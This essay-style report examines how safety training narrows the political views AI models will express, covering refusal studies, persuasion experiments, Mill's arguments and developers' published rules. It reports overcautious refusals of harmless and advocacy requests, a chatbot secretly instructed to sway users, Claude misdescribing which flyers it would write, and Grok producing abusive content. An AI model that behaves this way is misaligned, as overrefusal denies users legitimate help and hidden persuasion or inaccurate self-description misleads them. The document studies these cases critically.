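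Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained to give safe completions and the other to refuse. They used about 9,000 sensitive ChatGPT prompts, mostly about crime, with others about hate speech, sexual content and private data. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest. On a four-point scale, its helpfulness was slightly higher for prompts with harmless or unclear intent and more than a point higher for malicious ones. On 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

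The helpfulness gains may matter little to someone who wants an argument. The scale gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to an answer that only offers safety education, and 3 to a partial answer or a suitable alternative. A model could therefore gain one point by replacing a refusal with safety education, or two by offering a balanced survey when the user asked for a speech. Phan and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5.5, which rarely refused political requests but often volunteered opposing views. Later work such as *ALTSTEER* (2026) also adds explanations and constructive alternatives but keeps the refusal.

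### Drawing a line through politics

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to refuse political manipulation while still answering other political questions. They generated about 40,000 political requests that the model should refuse, added an instruction to decline them, and tried again with stronger instructions when it complied anyway. They then trained the model on its refusals with the added instructions removed.

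The model's refusal rate on targeted requests rose from 9% to 85%. Its rate of unsafe answers on three general tests of harm fell from 26% to 0.1%, but it also refused 74% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 2%. The refusals used in training all concerned politics, so the caution had spread to other subjects. Caution about crime or abuse might spread to politics in the same way.

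To help a model distinguish more sharply between requests it should answer and requests it should refuse, López-Ávila and colleagues generated pairs of requests on the same subject, one of each kind. In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 of the answerable requests to the training data and penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour on them. The refusal rate fell from 33% to 4% on permitted political questions, but only from 92% to 88% on the targeted requests. The technique also worked on a second model.

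So developers can limit the side effects of safety training with fairly little data. But the requests to be refused here include a good deal of ordinary advocacy. One asks for a compelling argument that Pakistan's army should be permanently disbanded and kept out of politics. Another asks the model to condemn Australia's enforcement of its refugee policy. Neither calls for violence or deception. The researchers generated political requests using 38 imaginary users, 28 of whom were radicals of the left, the right or some other kind.

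A model trained this way will explain a political dispute but refuse to take part in it. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that where to draw the line is a normative choice and that too much refusal can restrict legitimate civic use. The same technique might work if the line allowed the argument about the army and excluded a call to attack a barracks, but they didn't test that.

### Range and harm in the same test

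| Method | What it widened | Harm measured | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized sampling | Variety in stories, jokes and open questions | General safety and factual accuracy | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others |
| Soft Preference Learning | Variety of answers, including political stance | No separate test | Mistral 7B |
| Reward for coverage | Perspectives in one answer | None in the main experiments | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
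| Steering and pluralistic decoding | Match with survey opinion | Detection of hate speech and misinformation, not harmful writing | Base Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B |
| Refusals without the stock phrase | Answers to harmless requests | Harmful compliance, including jailbreaks | Four base models, 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| Safe completions | Helpfulness on sensitive requests | Policy violations and their severity | Two experimental OpenAI models; o3 and GPT-5 Thinking |
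| Boundary pairs | Answers to permitted political questions | General harm and political persuasion | Qwen3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation |

None of these studies measured both the range of political views a model will express and the harmful content it will produce. The verbalized sampling study included a safety check but no political test, while the Soft Preference Learning study included a political test but no separate safety check. López-Ávila and colleagues measured political answers and harm together, but they counted much of the range as harm. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which proposes another way to increase variety, similarly criticizes most evaluations for testing diversity or quality in isolation.

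The refusal studies show that many refusals of harmless requests aren't necessary for safety. Kim and Kim removed a large share of them by editing the training examples, and Yuan and colleagues got more helpful answers without a general loss of safety. This probably holds for harmless political requests too. The evidence on variety is less reassuring, because a method that makes every unlikely answer more common could also bring back false and abusive ones.

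Soft Preference Learning makes this risk easy to calculate. In its ideal solution, doubling $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 takes the square root of the odds between any two answers, whatever they contain. The table starts from the view that 40% of raters prefer and from an abusive answer that ordinary training has made a million times less likely than the favoured one:

| Odds against the favoured answer | $\alpha=0.1$ (DPO) | $\alpha=0.2$ | $\alpha=1$ |
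|---|---|---|---|
| Minority view | 1 to 58 | 1 to 7.6 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Abusive answer | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 4 |

The entropy term treats unpopular opinions and abuse alike, so the reward has to distinguish them. Using a safe-completion reward wouldn't be enough without rescaling it, because it runs only from 0 to 1. At $\alpha=1$, the worst answer would end up only about 2.7 times less likely than a perfect answer that was equally likely before training. A developer would need a much larger penalty for harm or a separate filter.

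Ordinary safety tests could also miss the problem. If a model gives an abusive answer once in 1,000 attempts, a test that samples one answer to each of 300 requests will turn up no abuse about three times in four. Anyone who widens a model's range by making rare answers more common needs to sample many answers to each request and check the rare ones for invented quotations as well as abuse.

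## What a narrower range costs and what harms it prevents

Keeping a model's range of views wide takes extra training and testing, so developers need a reason to do it. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known one in *On Liberty* (1859), whose second chapter defends the freedom to voice any opinion, however wrong or offensive others find it.

### Mill's argument and a speaker without convictions

Mill considers three possibilities about a silenced opinion. It may be true, in which case suppressing it denies everyone else the chance to find out, and only someone who couldn't be wrong would be entitled to do that. It may be mostly false but contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. Or it may be entirely false, and people still need to hear it, because without opposition they hold the accepted view as a prejudice and gradually forget what it means. Someone who has never heard a good argument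 against private property, for example, will probably struggle to explain why people should be able to own land and factories as well as personal belongings.

The first two possibilities apply to chatbots almost unchanged, because they concern what the listener misses, and an argument is just as sound when a model writes it. But Mill feared governments that prosecuted people for their opinions and neighbours who shunned them. A chatbot that declines to defend anarchism doesn't silence it in that way, because Proudhon's books are still available. The loss falls mainly on people who wouldn't think to look for them.

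The third possibility causes more trouble. Mill says it isn't enough to hear opposing arguments from one's own teachers, who attach their refutations. Many models do much the same in the balanced surveys they write by default. He says people must hear the arguments "from persons who actually believe them" and defend them in earnest. But a model will argue for antinatalism in one conversation and against it in the next.

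Mill wanted people to hear a view from those who believe it, partly because he thought believers would present it in its most persuasive form. A model can meet that requirement if it writes a case for antinatalism that antinatalists would accept as theirs, and researchers can test whether they do. Mill even allows a substitute for believers, saying that if an important truth has no real opponents, we should imagine some and give them the best arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could invent.

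But a believer also shows that an informed person can hold the view and live by it. You can ask her what she has given up for it, and she might change her mind as you talk. A model's essay can replace a pamphlet on antinatalism, but it can't show that anyone lives by the view. People who encountered radical views only through chatbots would miss contact with those who hold them, which Mill cared about, even if every essay were excellent.

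A lack of conviction may give AI one advantage, since listeners can dismiss a human advocate as being on the other side more easily than a machine that has no side. In experiments described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to an opposing message if they thought it came from AI. They were also more willing to share it and look for more information, and they felt less hostile to the other side.

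### Many writers and a few similar models

A newspaper that leaves out an argument does little damage if other papers print it, but a view that one chatbot omits may not appear in the others. Suppose four chatbots each omit a certain view 70% of the time. If their omissions are independent, a person who asks all four will miss the view 24% of the time. If all four omit it on the same occasions, the figure stays at 70%. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had very similar profiles in the Swedish study, which suggests that real chatbots may be close to the second case.

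The Oversight Board also points out that other companies build products on these models, so a refusal can spread to a writing tool or search service whose users don't know which model it runs on.

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) provides the best early evidence that shared models make people's writing more alike. People wrote argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Essays by different people were more alike when they wrote with InstructGPT, but not when they wrote with GPT-3. The passages people wrote themselves were no less varied, so the similarity came from the text the model supplied.

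This study is unusually relevant because it compares what people wrote with a base model to what they wrote with a tuned one. It doesn't isolate safety tuning, since the feedback also covered helpfulness, and both models are long obsolete. Users can now also ask for a whole draft instead of accepting occasional suggested sentences, which probably makes the effect larger because less of the finished essay is their own.

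When AI suggestions make people's writing more alike, they can pull it towards one culture's style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about cultural topics with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions pulled the Indian participants towards Western ways of writing.

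A writing assistant can also change what its user thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favour one answer. Their posts leaned toward that answer, and so did their opinions in a later survey. Because the slant was deliberate, an ordinary chatbot would presumably have a weaker effect. None of these experiments covered radical positions, but a committed anarchist may well be harder to sway than someone who lets the model finish a half-formed idea.

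### Does hearing the other side help?

Mill expected people to understand their own beliefs better after hearing them attacked, but experiments with AI mostly measure whether people change their minds or become less sure.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their views on housing, immigration and economic policy for up to 21 days. The AI failed to strengthen people's views when researchers told it to. Mill would welcome the loss of confidence if people had been surer than their reasons justified. But a person can also lose confidence because a fluent opponent overwhelmed her, in which case she may understand her own view no better than before.

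A contributor to Tech Policy Press warns that agreeable assistants could put each user in "a filter bubble of one" and polarise them. The failure to strengthen beliefs suggests that a few agreeable conversations don't harden people's views much. Years of them might, and an assistant that simply agrees still doesn't show users the objections to their views.

Hearing opposing arguments doesn't reliably make people fairer to their opponents either. Argyle et al. (2025) found that AI messages changed attitudes on the issues and shifted support towards candidates who shared the message's position, but had weaker and inconsistent effects on how people treated their political opponents. The case for a wide range should therefore rest on what people learn from it, because the evidence that it also improves how they treat opponents is mixed.

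### Persuasion by machines

The main argument for restraint is that models may persuade too well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with people who persuade others as a sport or a profession. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI that argued for it.

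Compared with a chat about something non-political, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. After this coaching, the debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, which was still 4.1 points less than AI.

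AI also increased participants' donations out of a £1 bonus by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's persuasive advantage. The AI averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much opinion moved, and accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones. Whether listeners thought they had been lied to had almost no relation to how much of the persuader's case was false.

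That last result is a problem for Mill, who relied on discussion to expose error. His defenders can reply that he was describing debate between opposing sides, and these participants heard only one. An opposing advocate might have caught the false claims, but could equally well have added more of them.

The effects also fade. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

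#### Eight weeks of hints

Hackenburg and colleagues made sure that a persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally.

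After eight weeks, support for a $1,500 monthly payment had moved by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is within the margin of error. A combined measure of three questions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from no effect. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Their views moved by 21 points, or 0.36 standard deviations.

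The hidden arguments failed partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to make them. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The arguments were also weak when made in passing. The estimated effect on people who did receive one was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

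The comparison somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect straight afterwards, while many users had seen the hidden arguments days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the arguments in the last 24 hours, the hidden instruction had an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, still under a third of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues also kept their instruction deliberately mild and used an issue that few people feel strongly about, so a company that trained a model to persuade could get a different result. Such a company might also lose customers, since users in the hidden-argument group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

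#### What this means for advocacy on request

The two studies cover different parts of a model's behaviour. The 1-point result concerns what a model adds without being asked. It should slightly reassure both people who fear covert manipulation and people who fear narrow default answers, since both assume that what a chatbot volunteers will shape opinion. The result applies less well to a user who asks directly about property and gets three views out of five, because that user is paying attention to the answer. And Mill's complaint was about what people fail to understand, which an opinion survey can't measure.

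The 21-point result is closer to what happens when someone asks a model to argue with them. Knowing that the chatbot is trying to persuade evidently offers little protection, since participants rated the openly persuasive conversation as far more persuasive in intent and far more biased than an ordinary chat, and it still changed their views. But a change of opinion is not a harm in itself, since good books cause it too, and a person who types "change my mind" has chosen to hear a persuasive case, as has someone who buys a polemic.

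The stronger worry is about third parties who didn't ask to hear the model's arguments. A user may post an essay the model wrote, or connect the model to thousands of strangers. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI was no longer more persuasive when it wrote like a human, which suggests that a single posted essay is about as persuasive as one by a good debater. The automated conversations are the new danger, and a developer can limit them by monitoring for mass use without refusing to write anyone's essay.

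Argyle and colleagues found that neither conversation nor tailoring a message to the individual was much more persuasive than one generic message. If they are right, a posted essay is nearly as persuasive as a chatbot. In that case, a model's refusal to write the essay achieves little when people can get a good one elsewhere.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. In the audits, Claude was among the models least willing to write one-sided posts and Grok among the most, so Anthropic's caution at least guards against a greater potential harm. OpenAI had moved in the other direction in April 2025, before any of these results, when it stopped treating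 mass manipulation as a critical risk in its safety framework, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

Selective refusal is also more serious when models are persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access to the models, the companies supplying them could tilt a public argument by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A chatbot that argues persuasively for one side and refuses the other does more political damage than one that argues badly for both. The evidence on persuasion therefore supports treating opposing sides alike more strongly than it supports refusing both.

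### Recruitment, abuse and false balance

Recruitment for a violent group can be disastrous even at a success rate that would make an election campaign a failure. If a pamphlet persuades one reader in ten thousand to join a terrorist organisation, people may get killed. No ethics board would approve an experiment that measured this directly, so the case for refusing to write such material rests on inference from milder persuasion. That inference seems sound enough to justify refusing, since little is lost when a model won't write the pamphlet.

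Mill accepted a limit of this kind. In his third chapter, he says that people may freely print the opinion that private property is robbery, but may deserve punishment for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house or handing it to the mob on a placard. In a footnote to the second chapter, he says that people should be free to defend tyrannicide as a doctrine, but that the law may punish someone for urging a particular killing if an attempt follows and there is a probable connection between the two.

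Mill distinguished between publishing an opinion and voicing it to an angry mob. Models that readily list arguments but often refuse to write flyers and social media posts apply a cruder version of this distinction. Mill's test depends on whether there is a mob, which a model usually can't determine. Most Facebook posts about property reach only a few relatives and acquaintances.

Abuse of minorities hurts the people who receive it whether or not it persuades anyone, and it can drive them out of a discussion. Restricting it may therefore increase the range of views that people hear, because the targets keep talking. This argument applies well to slurs and threats, but much less well to unwelcome opinions about a religion or immigration, since a member of the group concerned may find such an opinion painful and still be able to answer it.

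False balance is the opposite error from narrowness. A model that gives half a page to the flat Earth theory expresses a wider range of views but misleads its user. But someone has to decide what counts as settled, and the blog post *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* asks who decides "which perspectives are legitimate and which are 'fringe'". Mill thought people should be allowed to question even Newton's physics, because they could trust it more fully once critics had tried and failed to refute it. Einstein later showed that Newton's theory was only approximately right.

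Avoiding false balance is a good reason for default answers to leave out claims that the evidence has refuted. It doesn't justify leaving out antinatalism or anarchism, because these views rest mainly on values, which no measurement could refute. Nor does it justify refusing a user who knowingly asks for the best case for a fringe theory, provided the answer doesn't invent evidence.

### What developers' own rules allow

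The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for model behaviour, says a model should by default take no side on contested moral questions, but should generally argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion if the user asks. The Spec also says that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". OpenAI has since revised the document, for example by adding principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025.

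Users and business customers can't switch off some of its rules, including bans on hateful content about protected groups, on praise or help for violent extremist agendas, and on political messages designed to manipulate a particular person or demographic group. The last rule allows a persuasive speech for a candidate if it addresses everyone, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. If Argyle and colleagues are right about tailoring, this rule prevents less persuasion than it appears to, although exploiting someone's insecurities is objectionable even when it doesn't work.

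Under the Spec, the model should present the strongest arguments for each position but give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. For a radical view that 4% of people hold, that could mean one sentence in a default answer, or none. The Spec also includes an example in which a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. OpenAI's approved answer complies, but it opens by offering only ways in which his rule might count as effective, adding that these are "not necessarily 'good' in a moral sense", and it mentions the millions of deaths that his regime caused. Most readers will welcome that reminder, but the model has argued for something other than what the user asked, and a Stalinist would not accept the answer as a statement of their view.

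Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. It says Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and by default keep its opinions on the most divisive ones to itself. Claude should also be willing to steelman positions it doesn't hold, making the strongest case for them in terms their supporters would recognise and endorse. The document also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear, and it doesn't treat persuasive writing on request as dishonest.

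Anthropic's published rules set the more demanding standard for advocacy, yet in the 2026 audit by Phan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 gave less help with one-sided requests than its four rivals. Published rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, but training produces that behavior inconsistently, as OpenAI acknowledges about its own models in the Spec.

xAI has published less about what Grok should do. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including ones about baseball, and xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation). A version from July 2025 told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. That month Grok also posted praise of Hitler, which xAI blamed on other instructions that included not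 being afraid to offend. A developer can evidently widen a model's range and its capacity for abuse with the same few lines of text.

### Three requests under human-rights law

International human-rights law offers a more exact way to judge restrictions than a general appeal to safety or freedom. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, protects the right to seek, receive and share information and ideas. A restriction has to pass four tests:

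- **Legality:** a clear and public rule supports it.
- **Legitimate aim:** it protects something the treaty lists, such as other people's rights or public order.
- **Necessity:** no milder measure would work.
- **Proportionality:** the harm it prevents justifies the expression it sacrifices.

The treaty binds governments, but under the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, companies also have a responsibility to respect these rights. The Oversight Board already applies the tests to Meta's decisions about posts. They don't fit language models perfectly, because declining to write something is milder than deleting what someone has written, but the right to receive information is at stake in both cases.

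Suppose a user makes three requests about theocracy.

A model's refusal to explain what theocrats believe and why is hard to justify. The explanation threatens nobody's rights, and a student, a voter or a refugee from a theocracy could need it. Even if the user's motives are in doubt, the model can answer, because the same information is in any encyclopaedia.

A developer whose model refuses to "write the best defence of theocracy" could say that the refusal aims to protect religious minorities, who would lose their freedom if theocrats won. That aim is legitimate, but an essay doesn't take away anyone's freedom, and the treaty doesn't list protecting adults from persuasive arguments as a legitimate aim. Refusal also fails the necessity test because milder measures exist. The model can write the essay without abusing unbelievers or making false claims, and the developer can stop an account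 that posts ten thousand copies. López-Ávila and colleagues have shown that training can teach a model fairly fine distinctions within politics, so a developer can't easily argue that blanket refusal is the only option.

Legality is also a problem. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues describe the usage policies of all eight developers they studied as vague. A user who can't tell from the rules whether a model will write the essay can't object that a refusal broke those rules.

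A model is justified in refusing to write a leaflet that recruits young men for an armed group that wants to impose theocracy. OpenAI's rule against this is public, and its aim is to protect people's lives. The milder measure of adding a disclaimer wouldn't work, because the recruiter would delete it. OpenAI's Model Spec rejects this compromise in its example of a pamphlet for the Islamic State. Refusal limits expression only slightly as long as the model still explains the group's beliefs and how its propaganda works, and quotes the propaganda for teaching.

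For the third request, it is hard to decide which groups count as terrorists. The armed wing of the African National Congress carried out bombings against apartheid, and Nelson Mandela stayed on an American terrorism watch list until 2008. Governments also call peaceful opponents terrorists. A developer that adopts official lists will sometimes enforce a dictator's definition, so the rule should depend on whether the group attacks people and whether the text helps it do so. That rule still excludes the leaflet for Mandela's fighters. This is a real loss, though many people would accept it because a model can't reliably tell a just armed struggle from an unjust one.

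### Is neutrality a side, and may a company decline?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible (2025)* disputes the assumption above that a developer can stand apart from the argument. It argues that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. For example, a model that declines to discuss abolishing property leaves the institution of property unchallenged. Some people also reject tolerance and civility, values that most accounts of neutrality take for granted.

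The claim that a language model cannot be perfectly neutral is largely correct, but some models can still come much closer than others, as the paper's subtitle, *But Here Is How to Approximate It*, implies. A model that writes equally good essays for socialists and libertarians is closer to neutrality than one that refuses half of those requests.

A neutral model also shouldn't try to leave every opinion unchanged. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives an example from robotics. A robot penalised for any change in its surroundings will avoid breaking things, but it will also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. A news chatbot that could never alter its reader's views would be just as dysfunctional, because sometimes one side has better evidence. By this standard, the 21-point shift that Velez and colleagues measured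 might be harmful or educational, depending on whether the arguments were good.

A company may also say that it doesn't want to write for theocrats. Newspapers and printers turn down work too, and a law that forced a company to produce propaganda for views it hates would raise its own free-speech problems. Users can switch to a competitor or write the essay themselves. This is a strong argument against *compelling* developers to advocate views they reject, and it would be strongest in a market with many different models.

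Editorial discretion is a weaker excuse for how developers behave in practice. A newspaper prints its columns in its own name, but most readers attribute a chatbot's essay to the person who asked for it, so the user is closer to being its author than the company is. Only a handful of companies develop the leading models, and if those models all refuse to express the same view, switching between them doesn't help the user.

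A developer's right to decline requests also doesn't include a right to mislead users about what it declines. Claude told users that it wouldn't write flyers against any political figure, but then wrote them against Donald Trump and King Charles. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction, a company policy or government pressure has shaped or blocked an answer, and to say which one. A developer could still refuse the theocrat's essay under that rule, but the user would know that the company had made a choice and could find the argument elsewhere.
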